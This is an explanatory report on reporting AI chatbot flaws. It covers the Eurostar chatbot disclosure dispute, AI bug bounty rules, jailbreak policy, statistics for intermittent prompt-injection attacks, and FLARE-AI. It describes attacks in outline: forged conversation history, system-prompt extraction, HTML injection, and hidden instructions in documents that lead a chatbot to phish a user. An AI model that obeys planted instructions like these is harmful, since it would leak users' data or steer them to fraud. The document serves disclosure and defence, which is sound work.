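In the 2025 edition of its *Responsible Disclosure* policy, Eurostar asked people to email reports to a security address and include a clear description, supporting evidence, an assessment of the impact and a suggested remedy. It promised to deal "promptly" with reports that followed the policy, but set no deadline for acknowledging them and offered no financial rewards.

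Pen Test Partners emailed that address on June 11, 2025. Nobody acknowledged the report, so the firm sent a reminder on June 18, which also went unanswered. NCSC's model policy gives a company five working days to acknowledge a report, and June 18 was the fifth. Eurostar had not adopted that policy, so it is only a guide to what a researcher might reasonably expect.

On July 7, after 19 more days, one of Donald's colleagues sent a private LinkedIn message to Eurostar's head of security. According to City AM, the colleague was told to use the vulnerability disclosure program, which Pen Test Partners had already done 26 days earlier.

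Weeks later, Eurostar told the researchers that it had no record of their report. The company had outsourced its disclosure program and launched a new page with a form after receiving their first email. The 2026 edition of Eurostar's *Responsible Disclosure* policy replaces the email address with a link to a separate portal.

The researchers could hardly have avoided this. They had written to the address that Eurostar gave out, and a company that changes how it receives reports has to deal with those sent to the old address. It can forward new mail for several months, copy open reports into the new system, and tell anyone still waiting for an answer where their report has gone. If Eurostar took any of these steps, they did not work for this report. Willing quotes Donald wondering how many other reports had gone missing in the changeover. Eurostar has given no public figure, and others who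 sent reports may have given up after their first message went unanswered.

The email eventually turned up, and SiliconANGLE reports that Eurostar acknowledged overlooking it. "No record" therefore presumably meant that there was no record in the new system, while the email was unread or unassigned in the old one.

It is harder to establish what Eurostar fixed and when. According to Willing, Pen Test Partners confirmed before publication that all four flaws were gone, while SiliconANGLE refers only to "some" of them. Donald wrote that he did not know how Eurostar had repaired the flaws, or "if they even fully fixed every issue". The accounts would be compatible if he found that his original attacks no longer worked but did not learn what had changed, as may have happened. Even so, his doubt should count for more than a reporter's summary.

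Eurostar told City AM that it had "addressed promptly" any issues identified during early testing, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates of the repairs. The company was slow to answer the researchers who reported the flaws. Donald did not know whether it had been investigating the chatbot for some time before it contacted him. If its own staff had found the same flaws, they might have fixed them quickly while the researchers' email went unread.

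Pen Test Partners published its findings on December 22, which was 194 days after its first email. Eurostar's policy required reporters to keep everything they learned about the company's systems confidential, and it set no date or event after which they could disclose it. Taken literally, the policy would have barred the researchers from disclosing the flaws even after Eurostar had fixed them all.

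Eurostar kept the clause when it moved to the portal, along with the vague promise to be prompt, again without a deadline for acknowledging reports. The new portal may set one, but a researcher who hears nothing still can't tell from the policy page whether the company is slow or the email was lost.

### The blackmail remark

The closest published paraphrase of the remark is in SiliconANGLE, which reports that "a Eurostar security executive" suggested that if the researchers kept pressing the matter, it might be seen as blackmail. Pen Test Partners had sent its LinkedIn message to Eurostar's head of security, who may well be the same person, but the article does not give the executive's name or exact title.

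Other outlets described the remark more strongly. Hackread writes that the rail operator "accused" the team of blackmail, and City AM that Eurostar issued "blackmail accusations" during the exchange. Suggesting that something could look like blackmail is milder than accusing someone of it, but the remark might still have worried the recipient. It came from someone who could involve lawyers or the police, and Pen Test Partners' business depends on its reputation for testing legally.

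Donald replied in his published account that he and his colleagues were surprised and confused. They had reported a flaw in good faith, received no answer, and then sent a private message. "I think the definition of blackmail requires a threat to be made," he wrote, adding that they had made none. His definition is close to English law, which defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand made with menaces.

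This is largely one side's account. Eurostar's statements to City AM cover the chatbot, the safety of customer data and the company's general support for responsible disclosure. None of the statements the paper quotes disputes or explains the remark. Eurostar could have publicly pointed to a threat but apparently did not, which makes Donald's version more credible without proving every detail.

The lost email may help explain the remark. An executive who knew of no earlier report would have seen an unexpected LinkedIn message from a security company about a fault in the chatbot. Some people do use such messages to sell services or extract money. Eurostar had considered that possibility, since its policy already reserved the right to "deal appropriately with attack and extortion attempts". Even so, the executive could have asked when Pen Test Partners first wrote and had somebody search the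 old inbox. That would have taken a few minutes and probably ended the matter.

### How serious were the flaws?

Eurostar said that "no sensitive customer data was at risk". It told City AM that the chatbot was an experimental service without access to other systems, and that a customer login protected all data. Pen Test Partners largely agreed. Its researchers did not find, or claim to find, a route from the chatbot to bookings or accounts.

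The statement doesn't fully address the HTML flaw, however. A login stops a stranger from requesting a customer's booking from the server, but it gives much less protection against a script running in the browser of a customer who has already logged in, because the script may be able to send requests as that customer. Whether this could have happened at Eurostar depends on two things Donald did not establish: how the company had separated the chat window from the rest of its site, and whether an attacker could have got a script into someone else's chat.

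Michael D'Angelo raised a more thorough objection, arguing that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. He works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool that developers use to attack their own AI applications to find weaknesses. According to Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, he also co-founded the company behind it. OpenAI agreed to buy the company in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Someone who makes a testing tool has no obvious reason to play down chatbot flaws, although he may compete with a penetration testing firm for some customers.

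For D'Angelo, a vulnerability generally needs a crossed security boundary and a demonstrated impact, such as stolen data or an unauthorized action. He went through the four findings on that basis:

- Getting past the guardrail only let Donald steer the model with different text, which anyone can do with a language model. It would matter if the guardrail controlled access to something.
- System prompts are not inherently secret. Anthropic and xAI, two model developers, publish some of theirs.
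- The HTML flaw was a real web bug and Eurostar should have fixed it, but bounty programs commonly reject self-XSS unless it affects someone else.
- The loose ID checks might have led to other people's chats, but Donald had not shown that they did.

D'Angelo would have accepted the label "vulnerability" if Donald had read another user's data, changed a booking or run a script in an employee's browser. He thought the researchers' advice on hardening the chatbot was sound. He mainly objected to presenting the findings to the public as vulnerabilities, though he thought they would have been perfectly reasonable in an internal review.

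He is mostly right about severity, and the researchers nearly concede this. D'Angelo quotes their comment that the issues "weren't desperately serious". Donald saw the larger risk in the future, when the chatbot might handle personal data or account details. The two sides largely agree about what the chatbot could do in June 2025 but disagree about how much weight to give to what it might do later.

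D'Angelo's argument is weaker on the guardrail. In Kaya's experiments, forging a conversation's history made attackers several times more successful than typing the same request, so the flaw gave an outsider more control than a language model normally allows. At Eurostar, an attacker could have gained very little from this control, perhaps a system prompt and some use of the model at the company's expense. But the server's check, which was supposed to cover the conversation, did not work, and a developer who later added a booking tool might have relied on it.

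Requiring a demonstrated impact also creates a problem for careful researchers. Eurostar's policy told them not to put customer data at risk, but the most convincing proof of the ID flaw would have been somebody else's conversation. If companies accept only that kind of proof, they reward testers who access other people's data. A better rule is for companies to investigate when a report describes a plausible attack, and to have their own staff, who can see the server, find out whether it works. A Eurostar engineer could probably have checked the ID flaw in an afternoon by looking at whether the server ever loaded a stored conversation, and for whom.

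The bank in the Positive Security case wrongly assumed that its script flaw could not affect other customers. Eurostar's chatbot may not have had the same problem, but a company should check whether a flaw affects only the tester before it closes a report.

A fair severity rating for the Eurostar findings would be low, with a recommendation to fix the HTML flaw first and the other three before the chatbot gained any new capabilities. Companies tend to add such capabilities. Brille reports in *Eurostar lance son application officielle dans ChatGPT* that Eurostar has since launched an app inside ChatGPT that lets travelers search for journeys and fares. The app is a separate product with no known connection to these flaws.

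### Severity and handling are separate questions

Eurostar admitted that it had overlooked the email, so nobody there had read the findings and decided they were too minor to answer. An email describing a way to download every passenger's passport details would have gone to the same inbox and could have waited just as long.

Even if an analyst had read the report in June and fully agreed with D'Angelo's critique, the right response would have been short and polite. The analyst could have thanked Donald, said the HTML flaw would be fixed, explained why the other findings were rated low priority, and told him when he could publish. Donald might have disputed the rating, but he would not have needed to look for anyone on LinkedIn.

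The remark does not show that the flaws were serious or that Eurostar had something to hide, because a frightened or badly briefed executive can react the same way to a trivial report. McDonald's answered researchers within 40 minutes when they reported far worse flaws behind its hiring chatbot.

Eurostar also told City AM that it had a "well-established" system of security governance and employed outside ethical hackers. Both may be true, and commissioned testing is worth paying for, but hired testers have a named contact at the company who expects their results. Donald had only the published email address, which nobody seems to have been reading in June 2025.

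## Which chatbot flaws will a company accept?

The large AI developers decide which chatbot flaws to pay for mostly by asking whether a flaw could harm anyone other than the person typing. A message that makes an agent forward somebody else's email meets this standard, but one that makes a chatbot swear at its own user does not. The companies differ more over the cases in between, especially jailbreaks, and over how much proof they want.

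### Vulnerabilities, abuse and unwanted content

A vulnerability, such as a chatbot revealing another customer's order, comes from a loophole that the company can close. Abuse is harder to define because it uses a feature that works as intended. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until October 2025, give the example of an app that checks a new user's contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a huge list of targets. Google wouldn't remove the feature, but it would want to know about the missing limit.

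Unwanted content is anything the chatbot should not have written, such as an insult, a false statement or dangerous instructions. Developers generally want to hear about this too, but they ask people to report it through a feedback form and don't pay for the reports.

The same trick can count as a content problem, abuse or a vulnerability, depending on its result. Suppose a visitor tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions. If the chatbot then writes a rude poem, that is a content problem. If the visitor can automate the trick and collect a thousand new-customer vouchers, it is abuse. If the chatbot reveals a stranger's address, it is a vulnerability. A researcher should therefore start a report with what the attack achieved, then explain the technique.

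Google's current program doesn't pay for a prompt injection alone, but it does pay for certain things an injection can do to a victim. The name of the technique can therefore be confusing, and accounts that seem to conflict can both be right. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are outside the program's scope, while OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two among the bugs that qualify: a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

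Google's older rules similarly accepted leaked system prompts only if they contained sensitive information. Eurostar's prompt and most of those that Kaya's team extracted from small websites would probably not have qualified. Google's current program accepts planted HTML if it persists and reaches other users, but Ross Donald had shown neither at Eurostar. Michael D'Angelo's critique of Donald's findings was therefore close to the response Donald would have received from a large program.

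### The current rules compared

OpenAI runs two public bounties. The older one covers security. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November the company more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical flaws. OpenAI launched the other, the Safety Bug Bounty, in March for flaws that could cause real harm without meeting the definition of a vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Its staff can move a report between the two programs, so a researcher who submits to the wrong one shouldn't lose it.

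Google gathered its AI rules into one program in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure program to new reports in May and now directs them to its paid Anthropic Bug Bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate channel for jailbreaks. Microsoft has one bounty for Copilot, its consumer assistant, and another for the version built into its office software.

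| Program | Accepts | Excludes | Proof | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and other services | Jailbreaks and bad or false answers with no security effect | A security effect that staff can verify directly | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products; exceptional ones up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaked proprietary information, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks; content-rule bypasses with no demonstrable harm | Hijacks must work at least 50 percent of the time; other harmful agent actions need plausible, material harm | Up to $7,500 |
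| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive data, steal a model or cause a lasting outage | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, injections with no accepted effect | The reporter must verify the finding and show a clear threat | Up to $20,000 before bonuses |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary vulnerabilities, which go to the Anthropic Bug Bounty | The technique must work reliably across many prompts | Up to $25,000 in an earlier campaign |
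| Microsoft Copilot bounties | Attacks that manipulate the model's answers or extract information through them | Injections that affect only the attacker; flaws already known | A complete report for full payment | Up to $8,000 for these attacks |

OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a safety report, a quarter of its maximum for an ordinary critical vulnerability. To get the full amount, a researcher must also recommend a remedy, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. This is a lot to ask of an outsider who cannot see the code. A hijacked agent that leaks its user's private files may do as much damage as a conventional break-in, so the gap in payouts is hard to justify by harm alone.

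According to SecurityWeek, Google's top reward is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini apps. Attacks that steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in the rest. The higher figure in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* presumably includes bonuses.

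In late 2025, Microsoft paid up to $8,000 for what it calls inference manipulation, meaning attacks that change a model's answers without changing the model. It paid Zenity $8,000 for the Copilot Studio attack. An incomplete report of the same flaw earned a tenth as much. Microsoft's rules exclude kinds of flaw that it is already working to fix broadly. It is reasonable to avoid paying hundreds of people for one known problem, but a researcher can't always tell from outside which problems Microsoft is already working on.

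### Proof that the model did not invent

Chatbots can fabricate evidence of a security flaw. A chatbot asked to list the files on its server may produce a convincing list of files that don't exist. In a 2024 copy of its security rules, OpenAI warned researchers about this at length and said that a model pretending to be a computer or to reveal a secret does not count as a vulnerability.

OpenAI did not accept reports of code running inside the sandbox, the isolated space where ChatGPT is supposed to run it. Researchers who thought they had escaped the sandbox had to include the output of a command that identifies the machine. OpenAI published the output that the command gives inside the sandbox, so researchers could compare it with their own before sending a report.

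A shop can use the same idea without a sandbox. If a researcher suspects that the shop's chatbot can read other people's orders, they can open two accounts of their own, add an unusual delivery note to an order in one, such as "leave with the man who feeds the geese", and ask about the order from the other. If the chatbot repeats the note, it has read the order, because a model might generate a plausible name and address by chance but not a note like that.

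### Should jailbreaks count?

Google started paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 but excluded jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox (2024) give three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its effect on users is hard to judge. Second, Google rewards the first person to report each bug, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same bug. Third, a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, which would make it impossible to fix them all.

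Paying for every jailbreak could encourage duplicate reports. If Google paid $500 per jailbreak, a researcher could ask another language model to rewrite one successful prompt 200 times and submit every version. Google would have to pay for them all or argue about each one, and honest researchers would wait longer for an answer.

The point about sessions is weaker. It works for rude or silly answers, which are seen only by the person who sought them, but instructions for a weapon endanger people other than the one who extracts them. Brown and Jaycox themselves write that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects", and that researchers kept asking Google to include them. They planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to find ways to measure impact and recognize duplicates.

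For now, Google directs people to submit these reports through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn argue that the buttons capture details that its safety teams need, such as the model version, which is an advantage over most of the forms in Longpre's survey. But Google doesn't promise in its announcement to reply to users who submit feedback this way. A reply hardly matters when the report is about a single bad answer, but someone who has found a general method of defeating a model's rules needs an analyst who can ask them questions.

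Google's first-year results suggest that a narrow scope kept out noise. Brown and Jaycox report more than 140 submissions, about one in six of which led a product team to change something, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. The company paid out a little over $50,000. These figures don't show what reports, good or bad, Google would have received if it had accepted jailbreaks.

### The proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure

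Cattell and colleagues propose asking whether the model did something outside its stated purpose and limits, rather than whether an attacker crossed a security boundary. They call any such unexpected behavior a flaw, and their process for reporting it Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

The company would begin by publishing an extended model card, a document that describes the system's purpose, how well it should perform, and which problems the company can't or won't fix within about a year. A reliable way to get hate speech from a chatbot would be a reportable flaw if the card states that a filter blocks hate speech, but not if it describes a raw model with no protections.

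A researcher would submit sample inputs, the outputs they produced and an explanation of how the outputs contradict the card. The company would check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behavior breaks a promise in the card. A researcher who disagreed could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential data that the company didn't want to show the researcher. After accepting a report, the company would keep the samples and rerun them periodically, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

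This meets some of Google's objections. The harm no longer has to reach another user's session, because the broken promise is enough. Cattell and colleagues compare the endless supply of jailbreaks to spam that gets past a filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands may change little, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Applied to chatbots, this would mean accepting reports of methods and rejecting reports of single prompts. If the company can't fix a whole class of jailbreaks, it can say so in the card, where customers will see it.

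The proposal helps less with duplicates, since two methods can overlap just as two prompts can. It also lets the company write the card it will be judged against. If the card is vague, a researcher will find little that violates it, and Cattell and colleagues concede that the card for Mistral's base model was too sparse for the process. To address this, they propose a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the company never listed it. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

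Companies would also have to let someone else make the final decision on which reports are valid. This is less radical than it sounds, because bounty platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne already offer appeals or mediation, but OpenAI keeps decisions about safety rewards to itself. Cattell and two colleagues arranged a trial at the 2024 DEF CON conference, with model cards, statistical reports and an independent panel. Two of them work at Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, and the third works at AI Village, which organized the event.

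Their case for accepting reports of general jailbreak methods is convincing, but it is weaker as an argument for paying for them. Google's worries about duplicates and endless variations are mostly about money, and a company can log a report, thank the sender and explain what it will do without paying.

### Private bounties for dangerous subjects

OpenAI and Anthropic offer weapons-related bounties for universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as general techniques that reliably get forbidden answers whatever the question. A narrow jailbreak depends on the details of one request.

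OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), open from April to June, set five questions about biological dangers. Participants had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer all five from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI invited researchers it already trusted, and it vetted all other applicants.

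Anthropic has run similar contests for some years, at first offering up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in an unreleased safety system. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later contest that raised the maximum to $25,000 and concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tested the classifiers that act as the model's guardrails. The bounty is now permanent, so accepted researchers can submit jailbreaks at any time. They get free access to a version of the newest model, which they may use only for authorized testing.

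These contests address all three of Google's objections. The harm would fall on other people, so it doesn't matter that the jailbreak happened in the attacker's own session. Because the prize is for the first complete success, OpenAI doesn't have to sort out duplicates. A fixed set of questions also gives it a definite result to judge, however many other jailbreaks there may be. Google could presumably run a similar contest for its own models.

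OpenAI requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt, answer, finding and message, so they can't warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy makes some sense for a working recipe for biological weapons, but it is harder to defend for the general technique, especially once the company has fixed the weakness.

### When an attack works only some of the time

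OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least 50 percent of the time. In these attacks, an attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's information. The threshold means engineers can reproduce the attack and check whether a repair has worked. But the announcement doesn't specify how many times a researcher should try the attack, and a success rate based on a few tries is very uncertain.

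Suppose a researcher plants instructions in a web page and sends an agent to read it 20 times. The agent obeys 12 times, a rate of 60 percent, which seems to satisfy the rule. To see how far luck might have affected this, the researcher can calculate a 95% Wilson interval, a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. If p is the observed rate, n the number of tries and z is 1.96, the ends of the range are:

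(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 20 tries, the range for the true success rate is about 39 to 78 percent. The true rate could easily be below half, since an attack that works exactly half the time would succeed 12 or more times in about a quarter of such tests. With 60 successes in 100 tries, the observed rate is the same, but the range narrows to about 50 to 69 percent.

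Testing an attack a hundred times is a lot of work and often unnecessary. If an attack succeeds in all 20 tries, the range for its success rate is roughly 84 to 100 percent, and even 15 successes put the whole range above 50 percent, so only borderline attacks need longer tests. On a small shop's chatbot, a hundred tries might also break the policy's rule against heavy automated testing, and the shop would pay for every message.

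The company faces the same uncertainty when it checks the report. If an attack works 60 percent of the time and an analyst tries it ten times, it has about a one in six chance of succeeding fewer than five times and appearing to fail the rule. When the count falls just short, the analyst can combine these results with the researcher's if both tested the same version.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing the best of many prompts. If someone runs ten wordings 20 times each, and each wording has a true success rate of 40 percent, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one will succeed 12 or more times, an apparent rate of at least 60 percent. Researchers can avoid this error by picking the best wording first, then testing it again and reporting only the new count.

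Brown and Jaycox describe how this looks from the receiving end. Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a clear video. The report may be wrong, the staff may be making a mistake, or the flaw may appear only once in a hundred tries. Closely related models can also respond differently, and a change in tuning can make a flaw vanish and come back. A report on an unreliable attack should therefore include:

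- the product, the model name if the product shows it, and the date and time of each try
- the full text of the conversation, along with any page, email or file that carried the planted instructions
- every try, including failures, and whether each one began in a fresh conversation
- what counted as a success, decided before the count began
- which accounts the researcher used, and whose data the agent could reach

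The 50 percent rule is a fair condition for payment, but it doesn't measure danger well. If a planted instruction works one time in ten and the attacker can send it to the same victim seven times, it has a slightly better than even chance of working at least once. If the attacker sends it once to each of a thousand people, it would hijack about a hundred agents. A company should consider what the attacker loses when an attempt fails, which is usually nothing for an email.

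For some flaws, it hardly matters how often the researcher can reproduce them. If a shop's chatbot has once returned another customer's real order, its tool can reach records it shouldn't. A developer can confirm this by reading the code, so nobody needs to repeat the result.

### When the policy was written for a website

Most companies with a customer chatbot are very different from Google. A furniture shop, for example, might have adopted a standard disclosure policy some years ago. In the policy, the shop lists its web address and asks for reports of security vulnerabilities, but offers no money for them. The shop then installs a chatbot that can look up orders, and nobody updates the policy.

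If a company's disclosure policy doesn't mention chatbots or prompt injection, a researcher can't tell whether the chatbot is in scope, especially if a vendor's server handles the messages. An analyst who has only handled website bugs may also take a report of prompt injection for a joke. The researcher should ask the company before doing anything more than an ordinary customer would, particularly since the policy may not give permission to test the vendor's system.

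Most serious chatbot flaws are familiar web flaws, so they still fit older disclosure policies quite well. An online shop's web developer will understand a report that begins "I could read an order from my second account" but may not understand one that begins "your AI is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection."

The shop shouldn't copy the large developers' exclusions wholesale, however. OpenAI can send someone who got a false answer to a feedback form because it expects its models to make some mistakes and will deal with them in later training. But if the shop's chatbot invents a 60-day return period, customers may buy a sofa because of it. Inti De Ceukelaire described a chatbot that picked up a false discount code from a forum comment. Most bounty rules would treat that as unwanted content, but the shop would need whoever edits the help pages and the system prompt to fix it that day.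 That person probably doesn't read the security inbox.

Jailbreaks call for a different compromise. The shop can't retrain the model, and it would gain little from screenshots of its chatbot insulting the furniture. But it pays for each answer, so it should want to know if strangers are using the chatbot as a free programming assistant. It can then limit the length and number of messages, which will reduce its costs even if the jailbreak still works.

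The shop could settle most of this by adding a few sentences to its policy. It could name the chatbot and its vendor, and say that it accepts reports of anything that exposes another person's data, changes an order or runs code in someone else's browser. It could also give a separate address for reporting wrong or offensive answers, and ask for the number of tries and successes when an attack is unreliable. The shop would need to check with the vendor before inviting anyone to test the vendor's servers.

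The policy should also say what happens to reports that fit none of these categories, because the chatbot will probably gain new abilities before anyone revises the policy again. Microsoft now has an "In Scope By Default" policy that rewards important findings outside its listed programs, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. A furniture shop can't match the more than $20 million that Microsoft paid researchers in a year across all its products, but it can promise to read any report that describes a plausible way to hurt a customer, even if its policy doesn't cover that kind of flaw.

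## Who should receive the report when several companies built the chatbot?

A researcher should send a chatbot report to the company that can repair the flaw and to the company whose customers use the chatbot. These are often different companies, and as many as three can be responsible for different flaws in the same chatbot.

### One chatbot, three flaws

Suppose a bicycle shop has a chatbot on its website. A vendor supplies the chat window and the server to this shop and several hundred others, and a model developer's language model writes the answers. The shop has connected the chatbot to its order system, and customers can upload documents and ask about them. A researcher finds three flaws.

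The chat window renders the model's answers as raw HTML, so a script in an answer would run in the reader's browser. The vendor wrote the window and can fix the flaw for every shop at once. The model's developer doesn't need to change the model, because many of its users want it to write HTML.

The order lookup returns any order to anyone who types its number. The shop built the lookup, so the shop has to add the missing check, but it may need the vendor's help. To verify the customer's identity, the lookup needs proof of the customer's login along with the order number, and that proof has to pass through the vendor's server. If the vendor's software can't pass it on, the shop will have to switch the lookup off or email a code to the address on the order.

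The model also obeys text hidden in documents. A man selling a used bicycle gives the buyer a service record containing hidden instructions. When she uploads the record to ask whether the warranty still applies, the chatbot tells her to confirm her card details on a website he runs. The developer can train the model to resist such instructions, which will make the attack fail more often but probably not always. The vendor and the shop can limit the damage.

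| Flaw | If only the shop is told | If only the vendor is told | If only the developer is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shown as raw HTML | It can remove the chat window, but other shops stay exposed | It repairs the window for every shop | It has nothing to repair |
| Order lookup without a check | It repairs the lookup, if the vendor passes on the login | It can disconnect the lookup but can't correct the shop's code | It has nothing to repair |
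| Model obeys hidden text | It can stop accepting documents | It can remove unfamiliar links from answers in every shop | It can make the model more resistant, but may not know which chatbots are at risk |

The researcher can't count on the first recipient to pass the report to the right team. The shop might forward the HTML report to the vendor's help desk, where it would be queued behind routine requests, such as how to change the color of the chat window.

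The vendor may not have a better channel for reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found that 36 percent had no public channel for vulnerability reports, although only 8 percent of model providers lacked one. They excluded companies, such as shops, that only install a chatbot.

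A company with a reporting channel may also welcome some of these reports more than others. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, all nine mentions of unauthorized data access put it in scope, compared with 10 of 14 mentions of prompt injection. A company would therefore be more likely to accept a report about the order lookup than one about the hidden text.

A flaw that only the vendor can repair is still worth reporting to the deployer. McDonald's couldn't fix the code behind its hiring chatbot, but it was an important customer of Paradox.ai, which could. According to SC Media, McDonald's called the flaw an "unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider" and said it had ordered Paradox.ai to fix it immediately. A small deployer, such as a bicycle shop, has less influence over its vendor but can still switch the chatbot off.

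Each copy of the report should name the other recipients. Adam Pilton, an adviser at the security company Heimdal, told Communications of the ACM that failures with default passwords often happen when a company and its vendor each assume the other will deal with them. The same could easily happen with a report sent to both. The copies can differ, since the developer needs the document with the hidden text and the model's response, but not a customer's order.

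A researcher can often identify the vendor from the address the browser sends messages to. The model is harder to identify, and the researcher may not know whether the model, the system prompt or a missing filter caused the problem. In that case, the best first step is to report the flaw to the deployer and ask for the vendor's security contact.

### Twelve reporting systems and five problems

A flaw in a widely used model may affect dozens of companies, so a researcher may have to report it many times. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 places that receive reports about AI or propose a format for them. Four were channels run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their own systems. The other eight covered any company's AI and included CERT/CC, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and public databases of AI failures.

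Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. None represented a retailer or a company mainly in the business of customer-service chatbots, so the study is a better guide to reporting flaws in large models than flaws in a shop's order lookup. It identifies five problems:

- Channels are hard to find, and their terms are unclear. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine provide for public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations.
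- Scope varies, and so do the categories that each system uses. Google, for example, divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its bounty program.
- Forms ask for very different amounts of information. One of OpenAI's has four required fields, while CISA's has up to 20.
- Recipients rarely share reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers tell competitors about a flaw, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have it too.
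- Few systems explain what to do with evidence that may be illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated. Only one of the 12 had guidance on this.

Reporters and recipients also want different things from a form. Security researchers told the team that too many required fields would discourage reporting. Developers wanted more detail, including a way to find the exact session in their logs and the reporter's country, which can affect developers' legal duties. Both requests are reasonable. A developer who can't find the conversation may have to write back for details, but a researcher who isn't being paid for the finding may abandon a long form.

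### How the FLARE-AI form works

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Longpre, came out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. Participants called for standardized flaw reports, disclosure programs for AI and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. FLARE-AI, an open-source website that many of the same people helped create, is meant to provide a standard report and a shared way to deliver it. Companies would still have to set up the disclosure programs themselves.

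Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Its eight-step reporting form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site refers the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting a normal report.

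The other two answers determine which of four kinds of report the person fills in: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The bicycle shop's order lookup would be reported as a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it but nobody had yet. If the chatbot had instead given a customer dangerous advice about her brakes and she had crashed, that would be a real-world incident.

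In the second step, the reporter identifies the affected system and can add contact details. An early version had no option for an unknown model, so some people had to guess. The team added one, which would help almost anyone reporting a shop's chatbot.

Later questions depend on earlier answers. Reporters see questions about an attacker's methods and the access needed if they said an attacker could use the flaw, but not if they are reporting an accident. They choose a broad type of harm, then a more specific one, and rate its severity separately for individuals and for society. Academics had asked for the two ratings because a small error may barely matter to one person but do serious damage when millions see it.

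The reporter can also add steps to reproduce the flaw, files with a description of each, and plans for publication. The site suggests company policies the behavior may violate, based on the product selected. Only six of as many as 30 fields are required.

In the last step, the reporter downloads the report in a format that other organizations' software can read. The site preselects developers, coordinators and databases that seem relevant, and the reporter decides which should receive the report. A reporter who doesn't want to send it through the site can deliver the file directly.

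This works better for a flaw in a well-known model than for the bicycle shop's problems. When a reporter names a model, the report's recipients include its developer, but the developer couldn't repair the shop's order lookup or the vendor's chat window. The reporter would still have to contact those companies separately or ask a coordinator to find them. Longpre and colleagues suggest future work on flaws that spread through connected services and other parts of the AI supply chain.

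### Who has agreed to receive these reports?

FLARE-AI is a working demonstration. As of July 1, 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). For other recipients, the reporter gets a file and a list of where to send it.

CERT/CC is the clearest confirmed partner. Carnegie Mellon University, which houses CERT/CC, says that FLARE-AI connects to the center's online system for handling vulnerability reports. The FLARE-AI team also names MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as collaborators, and says that several of its partners have committed to connecting their systems. The team doesn't specify in its announcement which companies have committed, and a company could have helped design the form without agreeing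 to read the reports.

Testing has also been modest. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. Nobody has yet published a comparison showing whether people report more flaws with FLARE-AI or whether companies fix them faster. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still needed.

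### What recipients worry about

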